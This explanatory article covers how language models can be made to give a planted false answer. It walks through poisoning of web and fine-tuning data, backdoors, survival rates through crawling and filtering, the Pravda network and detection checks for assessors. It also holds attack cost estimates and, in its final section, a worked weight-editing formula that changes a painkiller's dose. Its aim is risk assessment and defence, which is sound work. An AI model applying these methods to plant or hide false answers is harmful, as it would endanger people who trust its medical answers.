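# Language models altered to give false answers, and how users' trust responds to errors

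## What an altered model is, and what it means to trust one

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write by processing a very large amount of text. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, including language models, in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Someone with access to the text a model learns from, or to the finished program, may be able to tamper with the model so that it gives one particular wrong answer to everybody who asks, in every new conversation, while the rest of its behaviour stays much the same. A wrong answer deliberately introduced in this way is a planted false answer.

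Somebody might alter a language model so that it misstates the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. The model would still answer questions about side effects, or about the maximum dose of other medicines, as well as before. But it would give the same wrong figure for the painkiller, in the same even tone, to anyone who asked, whether a parent or a nurse. People could poison themselves if the figure were too high, or go without relief or buy something else if it were too low.

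### Weights, training and sessions

The model contains layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The model calculates an answer from a great many weights at once. A person who opened the file would see only numbers, with no entry labelled "maximum dose".

Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples from across the internet and elsewhere, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is off, to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, to fit the model to a purpose. A developer might use sample answers to medical questions, or people's ratings of the model's replies. The developer or another company then combines the model with a chat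 window, filters and perhaps a web search to make a product. Ordinary use does not change the weights, which change when someone trains the model further, edits it or replaces it with another version.

A session is one conversation. The model works out each reply from its weights and the text of the conversation so far, which usually begins with standing instructions that the product's operator places before every conversation. Once the session ends, the model normally no longer sees any of that text, but its weights carry over to the next session. A pharmacist who spots a wrong dose and objects may well get an apology and the right figure, but the next person to ask will get the wrong one again, because the error is in the weights and the correction was only in the text of the pharmacist's session.

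### Three kinds of wrong answer

Unaltered models also make many mistakes, and most wrong doses that a model gives will not come from tampering. Some mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models can give inconsistent outputs even to identical inputs. One reason is that a model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model learned a fact only weakly in training, it may give the right figure on one attempt and a wrong one on another.

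Other mistakes are systematic but unintended. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, list flawed or biased training data among the causes of hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible. If most pages that mention the painkiller repeat a limit that regulators have since lowered, a model may give the old limit every time. A planted false answer can look exactly the same to a user, but somebody put it there on purpose.

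People who doubt an answer often ask again, which is sensible when errors are accidental. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unaltered model gives the right dose 80% of the time. Someone who asks in five fresh sessions will get the right dose in most of them about 94% of the time, and will get five wrong answers only about one time in 3,000 (0.2⁵). Now suppose that an altered model gives the same false dose 98% of the time. All five sessions will agree on the false dose about 90% of the time, and someone who sees them agree will be more confident in it than someone who asked only once.

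Asking a model the same question several times measures how much its answers vary, so it can miss a falsehood the model gives consistently, whether that falsehood came from an outdated web page or a saboteur. It can also miss accidental errors that are only guesses. If an operator sets the software always to pick the most probable word, the model may repeat an uncertain guess word for word each time.

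When a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, only a check against an outside source, such as the leaflet in a medicine's packet, can reveal the error. The leaflet can't show whether the error came from an outdated web page or from someone who tampered with the model. The difference matters to whoever runs the model, because a person who planted one false answer may have planted others and may try again. Unintended errors are probably most common where good sources are scarce, such as on rare drugs or in little-used languages. A tamperer can choose any subject, including the most ordinary questions, where users feel safest and are least likely to look anything up.

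### How a false answer gets in, and who might put it there

Poisoning means putting chosen text into a model's training data to change what the model says. In a ScienceAlert article, Seyedali Mirjalili, a professor of artificial intelligence, compares it to slipping a few rigged flashcards into a student's pile. Weight editing means changing a trained model's stored numbers directly so that it states a different fact. Usage of these terms varies. Mirjalili and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) both distinguish "data poisoning" from "model poisoning", and Mirjalili uses "model poisoning" for any alteration of the model itself after training, including weight editing.

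A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or some other condition. The simplest triggers are fixed strings inserted into the input, but the *Systematic Review* points out that an attacker can specify a concept instead, because language models can handle meaning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) explains that ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the bad behaviour appears only under very specific conditions, which testers are unlikely to test.

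The painkiller example needs no cue, so anyone who asks the plain question gets the wrong dose. If the model was altered by poisoning, this is trigger-free poisoning, which changes ordinary answers. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) uses its title phrase for false content that enters during training and needs no later activation. Such an answer is in one respect easier to find than a backdoor, because an ordinary question reveals it, but a tester still has to ask about that painkiller and know the right dose.

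NIST (2025), the United States' standards institute, distinguishes poisoning that degrades a whole model to make it useless from targeted poisoning, which changes the output on a small number of chosen inputs. The usual measures of performance generally reveal the first kind because they fall sharply, but they may miss the second. A general medical exam with a thousand questions might contain one on the painkiller's maximum dose, or none, so a false answer about the dose would lower the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point, too little to cause alarm.

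Several kinds of people could do this, with different levels of access. Someone who publishes web pages has the least access and the lowest costs. Mirjalili imagines a person who wants a model to repeat that eating lettuce cures cancer and publishes many free pages presenting this as fact. That person cannot make a developer collect the pages or keep them. The motive might be money, since the seller of a rival remedy gains if people come to fear ordinary doses of the usual painkiller. It might equally be ideology or mischief.

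A data supplier can influence the model more directly. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* raises the possibility that adversaries could infiltrate those contractors. For a bribe or out of a grudge, an employee who writes sample answers to medical questions could put the wrong dose in many of them without the contractor knowing.

Anyone can also alter an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights for download. They can then upload the altered copy as a derivative model, which is a model made from another by further training, merging, compression or imitation. The uploader has complete control over the copy but can't control who downloads it. Some uploaders might want to spread a particular falsehood, while others might only want to prove that it can happen.

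An insider at the developer may have access to the data, the code and the weights. NIST lists control of source code and of test data among the capabilities that poisoners have used. Someone who can change the test data can remove the question that would reveal the alteration. Insiders might act out of resentment, for pay or under threat.

The last party is the operator, the company or public body that offers the model to users. It doesn't need to break in, because it can choose the model, have it fine-tuned, or write the false dose into the standing instructions. Changing the instructions leaves the weights untouched and has the same effect on everyone who uses that product. The operator might want to steer customers towards its own brand or to satisfy a government. An honest operator, however, may be the victim of any of the other parties. All these motives are conjecture, but it is much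 easier to establish what each party can reach.

### Trust and reliance

Well before chatbots existed, engineers were asking why people follow faulty machines and ignore sound ones. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that AI researchers still build on, describes an example of each. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so put the benefits of automation at risk. Researchers usually call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse.

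Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Both conditions hold for the parent with the feverish child, who does not know the right dose and has a lot to lose if it is wrong. Trust in a language model is the user's belief that its answers are dependable. Reliance is acting on those answers, as when the parent measures out the dose the model gave.

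Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Lee and See place trust within a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and factors such as workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own judgement intervene along the way. A nurse who trusts the model may still look up every dose because the hospital requires it, and a parent who distrusts it may use its figure anyway at three in the morning. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure trust and reliance, treats trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a series of case-by-case decisions. A questionnaire in which users rate their trust therefore cannot show how many of them took the wrong dose.

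Overreliance is adopting the model's answer when it is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) pairs it with underreliance, rejecting correct answers, and holds that this can do as much harm. Both terms describe behaviour, while calibration describes the attitude of trust. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. They call trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. For a language model, calibrated trust matches how often the model is right on the kind of question asked.

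The painkiller example shows that whether trust is well calibrated depends on how "the kind of question" is defined. If the altered model is asked for the maximum doses of 200 medicines and gets 199 right, its accuracy on doses is 99.5%, and a user who trusts it to that degree is well calibrated as far as she can tell. Yet the model is practically never right about the painkiller. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for the degree to which trust follows the separate parts of a system, so that a pilot might trust one mode of the autopilot more than another. High specificity should protect users, but they need some reason to tell the parts apart. They can learn that a model is good at grammar and bad at arithmetic, but nothing in their experience distinguishes one painkiller from 199 other medicines. Because the painkiller is a common one, the 99.5% also overstates how often users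 get correct answers. If one dose question in ten is about the painkiller, one in ten gets a false answer.

A good record also misleads less directly. Lee and See say trust rests on three kinds of information: performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). People infer one from another. A user who has had many good answers from a model infers that it works properly and that its makers mean well, and she is usually right. With the altered model, the good answers are real and the developer may have meant well, but someone else put the dose there for a different purpose, so neither fact is evidence that the dose is correct.

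The parent may not discover the error through experience either. The harm from a somewhat excessive dose can appear late and be mistaken for something else. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) also report in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people keep following an assistant that is wrong every time when nobody tells them the correct answers. A general warning to trust the model less is a poor remedy. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cautions that lower trust may lead people looking for health information to avoid such systems altogether, without making them better at deciding when to rely on an answer. A parent who stopped using the model because of such a warning would avoid one false answer but lose its correct answers on 199 other medicines.

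## Judging whether false training data could have reached a model

Few developers publish their training data, so an assessor who suspects that a model learned a false painkiller dose during training usually can't search the data for it. She can instead estimate how likely it is that an outsider placed the false text where the developer would collect it, that the text survived the developer's filters, and that enough of it remained to change the finished model's answers. Researchers have quantified all of these steps, though mostly for small models and seldom for the same kind of falsehood.

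### How repetition shifts an answer

During pretraining, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty. For each token (a word or a piece of a word) in the training text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Each page with the false dose therefore makes the false figure slightly more probable after words such as "the maximum daily dose is". Each page with the right dose raises the probability of the right figure, which lowers that of the false one because the probabilities add up to one.

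Suppose 900 pages give the right dose for the painkiller and 100 give the false one. If the model gives the right dose probability p and the false one 1 − p, the total penalty is −900 log p − 100 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.9. A model that fitted its data perfectly would therefore match the shares in the data. Software that picks words at random according to their probabilities would show the false dose to one user in ten, and software that always picks the most probable word would show it to nobody. To get the false dose 98% of the time with random picking, a saboteur would need 49 false pages for every true one. Real models don't fit their data perfectly, and fine-tuning changes the probabilities again. But the calculation shows why trigger-free poisoning is difficult, since the false pages have to compete with every page that already has the right answer.

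A backdoor largely avoids competition from ordinary training data. The model learns how to respond to the trigger from examples that contain it. If nobody else uses the trigger phrase, the saboteur wrote all of those examples, so adding more ordinary pages doesn't contradict them.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the mix of true and false text directly. They continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 facts. For each fact, some passages stated the truth and others stated one plausible falsehood, such as that Marseille is the capital of France, in styles ranging from encyclopaedia entries to forum posts. When a tenth of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. The rate rose to 27–33% when half were false and to more than 55% when nine-tenths or all were false, with a peak of about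 64% in the largest model. Roughly a quarter to a third of answers matched neither version. The paper's abstract gives a rate of over 55% for "50–100%" poisoning, but the detailed results reach that rate only near the top of the range.

Those percentages are shares of a training set that contained only passages about these particular facts. To match a share of one tenth, someone posting on the open web would have to write a tenth of everything the model reads about, for example, the capital of France. The experiment is closer to a hospital that updates a general model on its own small collection of drug documents, where one careless or hostile contributor might write half the statements about a medicine.

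Churina and colleagues also found that answers tended to flip abruptly after long periods without change. When every passage was false, a shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens, so an early check could still find the right answer. Concrete, commonly stated facts shifted more than specialised ones, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a familiar fact is safe because the model learned it well. One model that had correctly named the puck in ice hockey began to call it a ball. It also began to break instructions about the format of its answers, and a tester might notice that first.

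### Whether an outsider can place the text

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment left on someone else's page would end up in a training dataset. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities. The first is the probability that a page has a comment system, which was true of 3.4% of the 181,857 archived pages they scanned.

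This first factor is probably too high, because a page may show old comments but accept no new ones, or accept them only from registered users. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without creating an account. They did not multiply their estimate by that figure. A determined person can register accounts, but each one takes time to create, and site owners can block it.

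An assessor can give very little weight to the possibility that false text reached a model through adverts, even though anyone with money can buy space on thousands of sites at once. Most adverts load only after a page opens in a browser, and Common Crawl stores the page as it was before they load. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text adverts in them. When they collected 10,000 pages again with a full browser, most of the adverts were in sealed frames that the text extraction could not read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser.

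Wikipedia is a more serious candidate. Developers copy it from periodic snapshots, so a false edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in the copy even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they used, so they concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that dataset through Wikipedia alone. In Dolma 3, a newer open dataset, Wikipedia is only 0.067% of documents, according to Graf and colleagues. Multiplying that by 6.5% gives about 0.004%. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the 0.067% is a share of documents and the 4.3% is probably a share of text. Still, an assessor who applies the 0.27% figure to another model could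 be far off, and should ask the developer how much weight Wikipedia had.

### Whether it survives collection and filtering

A comment on a web page can enter training data only if it survives the software that converts the page to plain text, which is designed to keep the main content and discard menus and other clutter. Graf and colleagues tested this on archived pages, because posting on real sites could have harmed their users. They replaced genuine comments with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the usual extraction tool. It kept the inserted comment 71.9% of the time.

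Filters come next. The first set applies rules about such things as length, repetition and blocked addresses, and 28.8% of the pages passed. Of those, 40.4% passed a check that they were in English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed an automatic rating of quality. Multiplied together, these leave 5.5%. The full estimate is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

If someone tried to comment on every page in the archive, about one page in 750 (0.13%) would reach the training data with the comment in it. The paper's introduction rounds this up to 0.15%. The share would fall to about 0.03% if they could use only comment sections that need no account, assuming those pages survive the filters as often as the others.

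The filters barely distinguished planted text from ordinary comments. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted text, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a false sentence under a well-written article is kept or discarded with the article. For the same reason, a saboteur gains little from polishing the comment. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, the comments did not get through significantly more often.

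Some developers also use a language model to paraphrase web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed every filter. After paraphrasing, planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and a trigger attached to harmful content survived in 6.7%. But a plain claim that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing is a much better defence against crude backdoors than against ordinary false sentences, because a good paraphrase preserves a sentence's meaning.

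An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 186,000 pages at random (250 ÷ 0.00134). Since 96.6% of those pages would have no comment section, the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments. A small group could automate that, although the estimate leaves out spam filters and moderators, which Graf and colleagues could not see from the archived pages.

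The 0.13% is a share of the pages in the crawl. The filters also remove most ordinary pages, so the planted share of what remains could be higher. The estimate also depends on a single set of filters, those of Dolma 3, and the large commercial developers may collect and filter pages differently. An assessor with access to a developer can find out how it handles pages instead of relying on this estimate. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments from pages before training, give less weight to pages that anyone can write on, or compare copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors added. If a developer already strips comments, almost no false data can reach the model through them, whatever the other factors are.

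### Whether it changes the finished model

Graf and colleagues tested what surviving comments would do by training models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and mixing short passages that favoured one company over a rival into the training data. The pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers, used 40 in training and kept 20 for the test. They then compared the probability of an answer that favoured the promoted company with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. In models trained without the added passages, the answer favouring the promoted company was more probable 52–55% of the time, close to chance.

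They measured the shift after pretraining and again after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example conversations that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuning data contained no poison. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models. The amounts of poison in the third column are based on the length of training, about 40 tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Poison as a share of training text | Poison in tokens | Shift before tuning (percentage points) | Shift after tuning (percentage points) |
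|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, the 709-million-parameter model kept 4%, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 14%. At the lower doses, the largest model kept somewhat more, about a fifth. With 20 test questions for each of three pairs, a shift of 2.6 points is fewer than two answers in 60, which could easily be chance. The largest model showed no effect after tuning when the passages had no labels marking the question and the answer, and ordinary web comments usually have no such labels.

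Tuning may not remove the effect of poisoned training data, even in models large enough to be useful. Zhang and colleagues trained models from 604 million to 7 billion parameters with 0.1% of the text poisoned to plant either false facts or product preferences. The false facts covered 50 comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, and the poisoned text always supported the wrong answer. The researchers then tuned the models in two stages, first on sample conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. The poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more than clean models did, for both facts and products. When asked whether Texas was larger than California, one of the 7-billion-parameter models replied that it was slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states that were consistent with that answer.

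The amount of poisoned data doesn't explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues planted about 100 million tokens across 100 comparisons, or roughly a million each if divided evenly, while Graf's biggest model was given up to 52 million about a single pair of companies. The two groups used different tuning data, and neither tried the other's. Zhang's models were also trained on only a twentieth of the text used in a full training run. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, against 63% for the fully trained version, so it may have learned the true facts less firmly.

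The study closest to the painkiller case is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, by Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025). They simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular training dataset, by replacing a small part of it with medical misinformation. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that discusses the experiment, concludes that such benchmarks fail to detect poisoned models.

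The small share and the low price make this result alarming, and the medical setting makes it relevant, but the 4.8% refers to harmful statements in general. It doesn't mean that the model gave one chosen false answer to everyone who asked. A model that has read 2,000 assorted articles against vaccines may become somewhat more likely to repeat one of their many claims, while its answer to any single question stays mostly right. The five dollars also paid only for writing the articles. Alber and colleagues put them straight into the dataset, so the cost of getting them through collection and filtering doesn't appear. (Their remedy, which checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships, works after training and can't show how a falsehood got in.)

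### What the 250-document result covers

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. To test a model, they added the trigger to ordinary text and measured the perplexity of what the model wrote next. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

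Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

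They found much the same in fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour was to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. This should worry anyone who buys fine-tuning data from contractors, because they can't dilute a few hundred bad examples by ordering more good ones. Fine-tuning also comes late, so there is less clean training afterwards that could weaken whatever the contractor planted.

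The experiment doesn't support the inference that 250 web pages are enough to make any model give any false answer. Its models learned to produce gibberish in response to a cue that no clean document contained, whereas a false dose has to compete with the correct pages about the painkiller, and a larger training set usually has more of those. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining lasts through realistic tuning. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further clean training slowly weakened the effect.

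Zhang and colleagues also found that different behaviours need different amounts of poisoned training text. Their gibberish backdoor survived tuning when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. People sometimes quote that figure as if it applied to false beliefs, which the researchers tested only at 0.1%. Their attempt to make models comply with harmful requests failed even at 0.1%, before the models had any safety training.

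Graf's table nevertheless gives some support to the idea that the effect of claims without a trigger also depends on the amount of poison, and little on how much other text surrounds it. Before tuning, the smallest model shifted by 9.5 points with 260,000 tokens of poison, and the largest shifted by 11.2 points with 520,000, although poison made up ten times as large a share of the smaller model's text. At 2.6 million and 5.2 million tokens, the shifts were almost identical. This is similar to what Souly and colleagues found.

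But the figure of 250 documents doesn't carry over from one experiment to the other, because Souly's documents were much longer than the comments Graf and colleagues used. Souly's averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total. If each comment is roughly 50 tokens, an attacker would need more than 8,000 comments to supply as much text, and 250 comments would supply about 3% of it. When Graf and colleagues calculate how many pages an attacker must try, they count a page with one short comment as equal to one of Souly's documents, which probably makes the attack look too easy.

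Citroën against Renault is also a favourable case for the attacker, because the question has no settled answer and clean models were close to even on it. A medicine's maximum dose is settled, and thousands of pages may repeat it. If 50,000 pages in the training data give the right dose, 250 false ones make up about 0.5% of the total, far below the 10% share at which Churina and colleagues saw false answers only 5–9% of the time. For a drug that only 20 pages mention, 250 false pages would be an overwhelming majority, and far fewer might be enough. Graf and colleagues likewise expect attackers to saturate the available material more easily in languages with little text online.

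None of these experiments shows how many documents it would take to make a finished, full-sized assistant misstate a well-documented fact, but an assessor can still rank the risks. A planted answer is quite plausible if it concerns a rare drug, is in a little-used language, or appears in a model recently updated on a small specialist collection. It is much less plausible that web comments alone could make a large general model give a false dose for a household painkiller. If such a model gives one consistently, someone with more direct access is more likely to be responsible.

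### Real campaigns and live search

The most discussed real case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages and attract few human readers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their responses. It described the network as an attempt to influence language models by publishing large amounts of text online for their web crawlers to collect.

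Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed that reading later in 2025, in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Those references clustered on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers took this as a sign that the chatbots had found little else to cite. Their results aren't directly comparable with NewsGuard's, because NewsGuard built its questions around claims it already knew the network was spreading, and the choice of questions can change such figures a lot.

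Neither test is good evidence about poisoned training data. A chatbot that links to a recent article has normally just fetched it through a live web search, and the text enters the session in the same way as the user's question. The model's weights may contain nothing false. In that case, the operator can fix the problem by blocking the sites, without retraining or replacing the model. An assessor can often tell whether a false claim came from search results or training data by asking the same question with search switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from the search results. If it remains, the assessor can check when it was first published, because a claim first published after the developer stopped collecting training data must have reached the model some other way.

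## Judging whether a model, its instructions or its memory were changed after training

Someone who can't get a false painkiller dose into the pretraining data may still be able to change the model, or the product around it, later. They can fine-tune the model on false examples, edit its weights directly, add a sentence to its standing instructions, or get a false note into the memory that some assistants keep about each user.

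These changes affect different groups of users, which helps an assessor narrow down the cause before inspecting any files. Suppose a hospital's assistant gives a nurse the wrong dose. If a colleague with a new account gets the right one, the nurse's saved memory is the most likely cause. If both get the wrong dose, but the same model gives the right one without the hospital's instructions and documents, somebody probably changed one of those. If the model is still wrong without them, the error is in the weights, and the assessor can compare its answer with that of the copy the original developer published. Each comparison takes several new sessions, because answers also vary by chance.

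### Fine-tuning on false examples

Fine-tuning requires example questions and answers, and either a copy of the model's weights or an account with a company that sells fine-tuning. A customer of such a company never handles the weights and changes only its own version of the model. A clinic that fine-tuned a commercial model on false doses would therefore mislead only its own patients. A contractor who writes examples for a developer needs neither the weights nor an account, because the developer does the training.

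In fine-tuning, as in pretraining, a few examples can tie a cue to a response because nothing else in the data contradicts them. For example, a very simple model might have two adjustable numbers, a and b. Its score for the false dose is a + b·c, where c is 1 if the question contains the cue and 0 otherwise, and its probability of giving that dose is 1/(1 + e^−score). If a starts at −4 and b at 0, the model gives the false dose 1.8% of the time, with or without the cue.

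Suppose this model is then trained on 1,000 ordinary examples that give the right dose and 20 that contain the cue and give the false one. The 20 push both a and b up. The ordinary examples push a back down but don't affect b, because b is multiplied by zero when the cue is absent. So b keeps rising. If it reaches 8 while a stays near −4, the score with the cue is 4 and the model gives the false dose 98.2% of the time. Without the cue, the rate is still 1.8%. A real model has billions of weights and no built-in input that marks the cue, but it can learn during training to detect whatever distinguishes the 20 examples from the rest.

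*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model consistently treat a chosen phrase as negative, even in tasks that none of those examples covered. Larger models were easier to poison. The models tested are long out of date, and a shift in tone is cruder than a specific false dose, but Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results from 2025 are consistent with these findings.

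Without a cue, the false examples have to raise *a* itself, while the ordinary examples work against them. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested changes of this kind in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They used summaries of 1,200 hospital patients' notes, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. For each patient, they generated a sound answer and a harmful answer to each of three requests, about COVID-19 vaccination, medication and diagnostic tests. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin, or ordered unnecessary scans. This was trigger-free poisoning, because the questions in the experiment contained no secret triggers, although the paper's introduction describes backdoors that use them.

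The table shows how often three of the models recommended the vaccine or the dangerous pair of drugs, as a percentage of test patients. For the last column, the researchers did not change the weights and instead put the harmful request in the instructions.

| Model | Advice | Unaltered | Fine-tuned on sound answers | Fine-tuned on harmful answers | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
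| GPT-4o | Vaccine | 88.1 | 99.5 | 20.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4 | Vaccine | 100 | 99.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Vaccine | 99.5 | 100 | 12.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | Drug pair | 1.0 | 0.5 | 60.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4 | Drug pair | 0.5 | 1.0 | 77.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Drug pair | 3.0 | 5.5 | 94.5 | 86.0 |

These are large effects, but the saboteur in this experiment controlled the entire training file. When Yang and colleagues mixed sound and harmful answers, harmful advice became more common as the harmful share grew. For CT scans and X-rays, it kept increasing until about three-quarters of the examples were harmful. The number of harmful examples presumably rose with their share, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Still, it suggests that a contractor who writes 2% of a file could plant a backdoor much more easily than he could change the plain answer to a question that other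 contributors also cover.

Bad advice alone is weak evidence that a model was altered. In the same experiment, an unaltered Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for only 8% of the patients, while an unaltered GPT-4 recommended it for all of them. An assessor who saw only Llama's answers might well suspect that it had been altered.

General medical exams wouldn't settle whether a model had been altered. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4o models trained on harmful answers with models trained on sound ones, using three standard question sets. They judged the differences negligible, but the model trained to prescribe the drug pair scored 61.2% on one set, against 67.7% for its sound counterpart, a gap about three times its standard error. The model trained to order needless scans, however, did slightly better than its counterpart on all three sets. An assessor with only the suspect model would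 have no counterpart for comparison, and so wouldn't know whether 61.2% was low.

The best record of fine-tuning is the file of examples. A provider's logs may also show who submitted the file, when, and which model they started from. A doctor could read a thousand answers in a few days, although the harmful ones in this study came with plausible medical reasons. Passing the job to another model may not work. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at telling the sound answers from the harmful ones. (Random guessing between equal numbers of each would get half right, so the figure may count only the harmful answers it caught.)

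People who download a fine-tuned model often don't get the file of training examples, so they can only inspect the weights. Many fine-tuners train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they add to the original ones. In Llama-3.3 70B, adapters trained on harmful answers tended to have larger extreme values than adapters trained on sound answers. But Yang and colleagues concede that nobody can call one model's weights unusually large without a clean baseline, so large values are only a reason to investigate.

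### Editing the weights directly

Someone who edits a model's weights needs the weights file and a way to get the altered file to users, either by publishing it or by replacing the copy on a company's server. The most likely culprits are therefore insiders and people who upload altered copies of open-weight models. The editor has to write down only the false fact and doesn't need a file of training examples.

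The usual method treats part of the model as a lookup table. Each layer contains a block with two matrices, which are grids of weights. The first helps turn the incoming signal into a list of numbers that represents the subject of the text, such as a particular medicine. Researchers call this list the key, k. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key to produce another list, the value, which carries associated information that later layers turn into words. To change a fact, the editor searches for a new value, v*, that makes the false wording probable, and then changes W so that the old key leads to it. The new matrix, W*, follows from a formula:

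W* − W = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v* − Wk is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one the layer now gives. The other terms determine how far the change spreads to other keys. C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, so the update can avoid the directions those keys use most. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The change is rank-one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

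This example uses two numbers per list and sets C to the identity matrix, so C drops out of the formula. Let W have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and let the painkiller's key be k = (1, 1). Multiplying each row by the key and adding gives 3 + 1 = 4 and 1 + 2 = 3, so the value is (4, 3). Suppose the first number is the maximum daily dose in grams and the editor wants it to be 8, so v* = (8, 3).

The gap is (8, 3) − (4, 3) = (4, 0), and kᵀk = 1 + 1 = 2. The change to the first row is therefore 4 × (1, 1)/2 = (2, 2), and the change to the second row is zero. The new matrix has rows (5, 3) and (1, 2). Multiplying it by the painkiller's key gives (5 + 3, 1 + 2) = (8, 3), as the editor intended.

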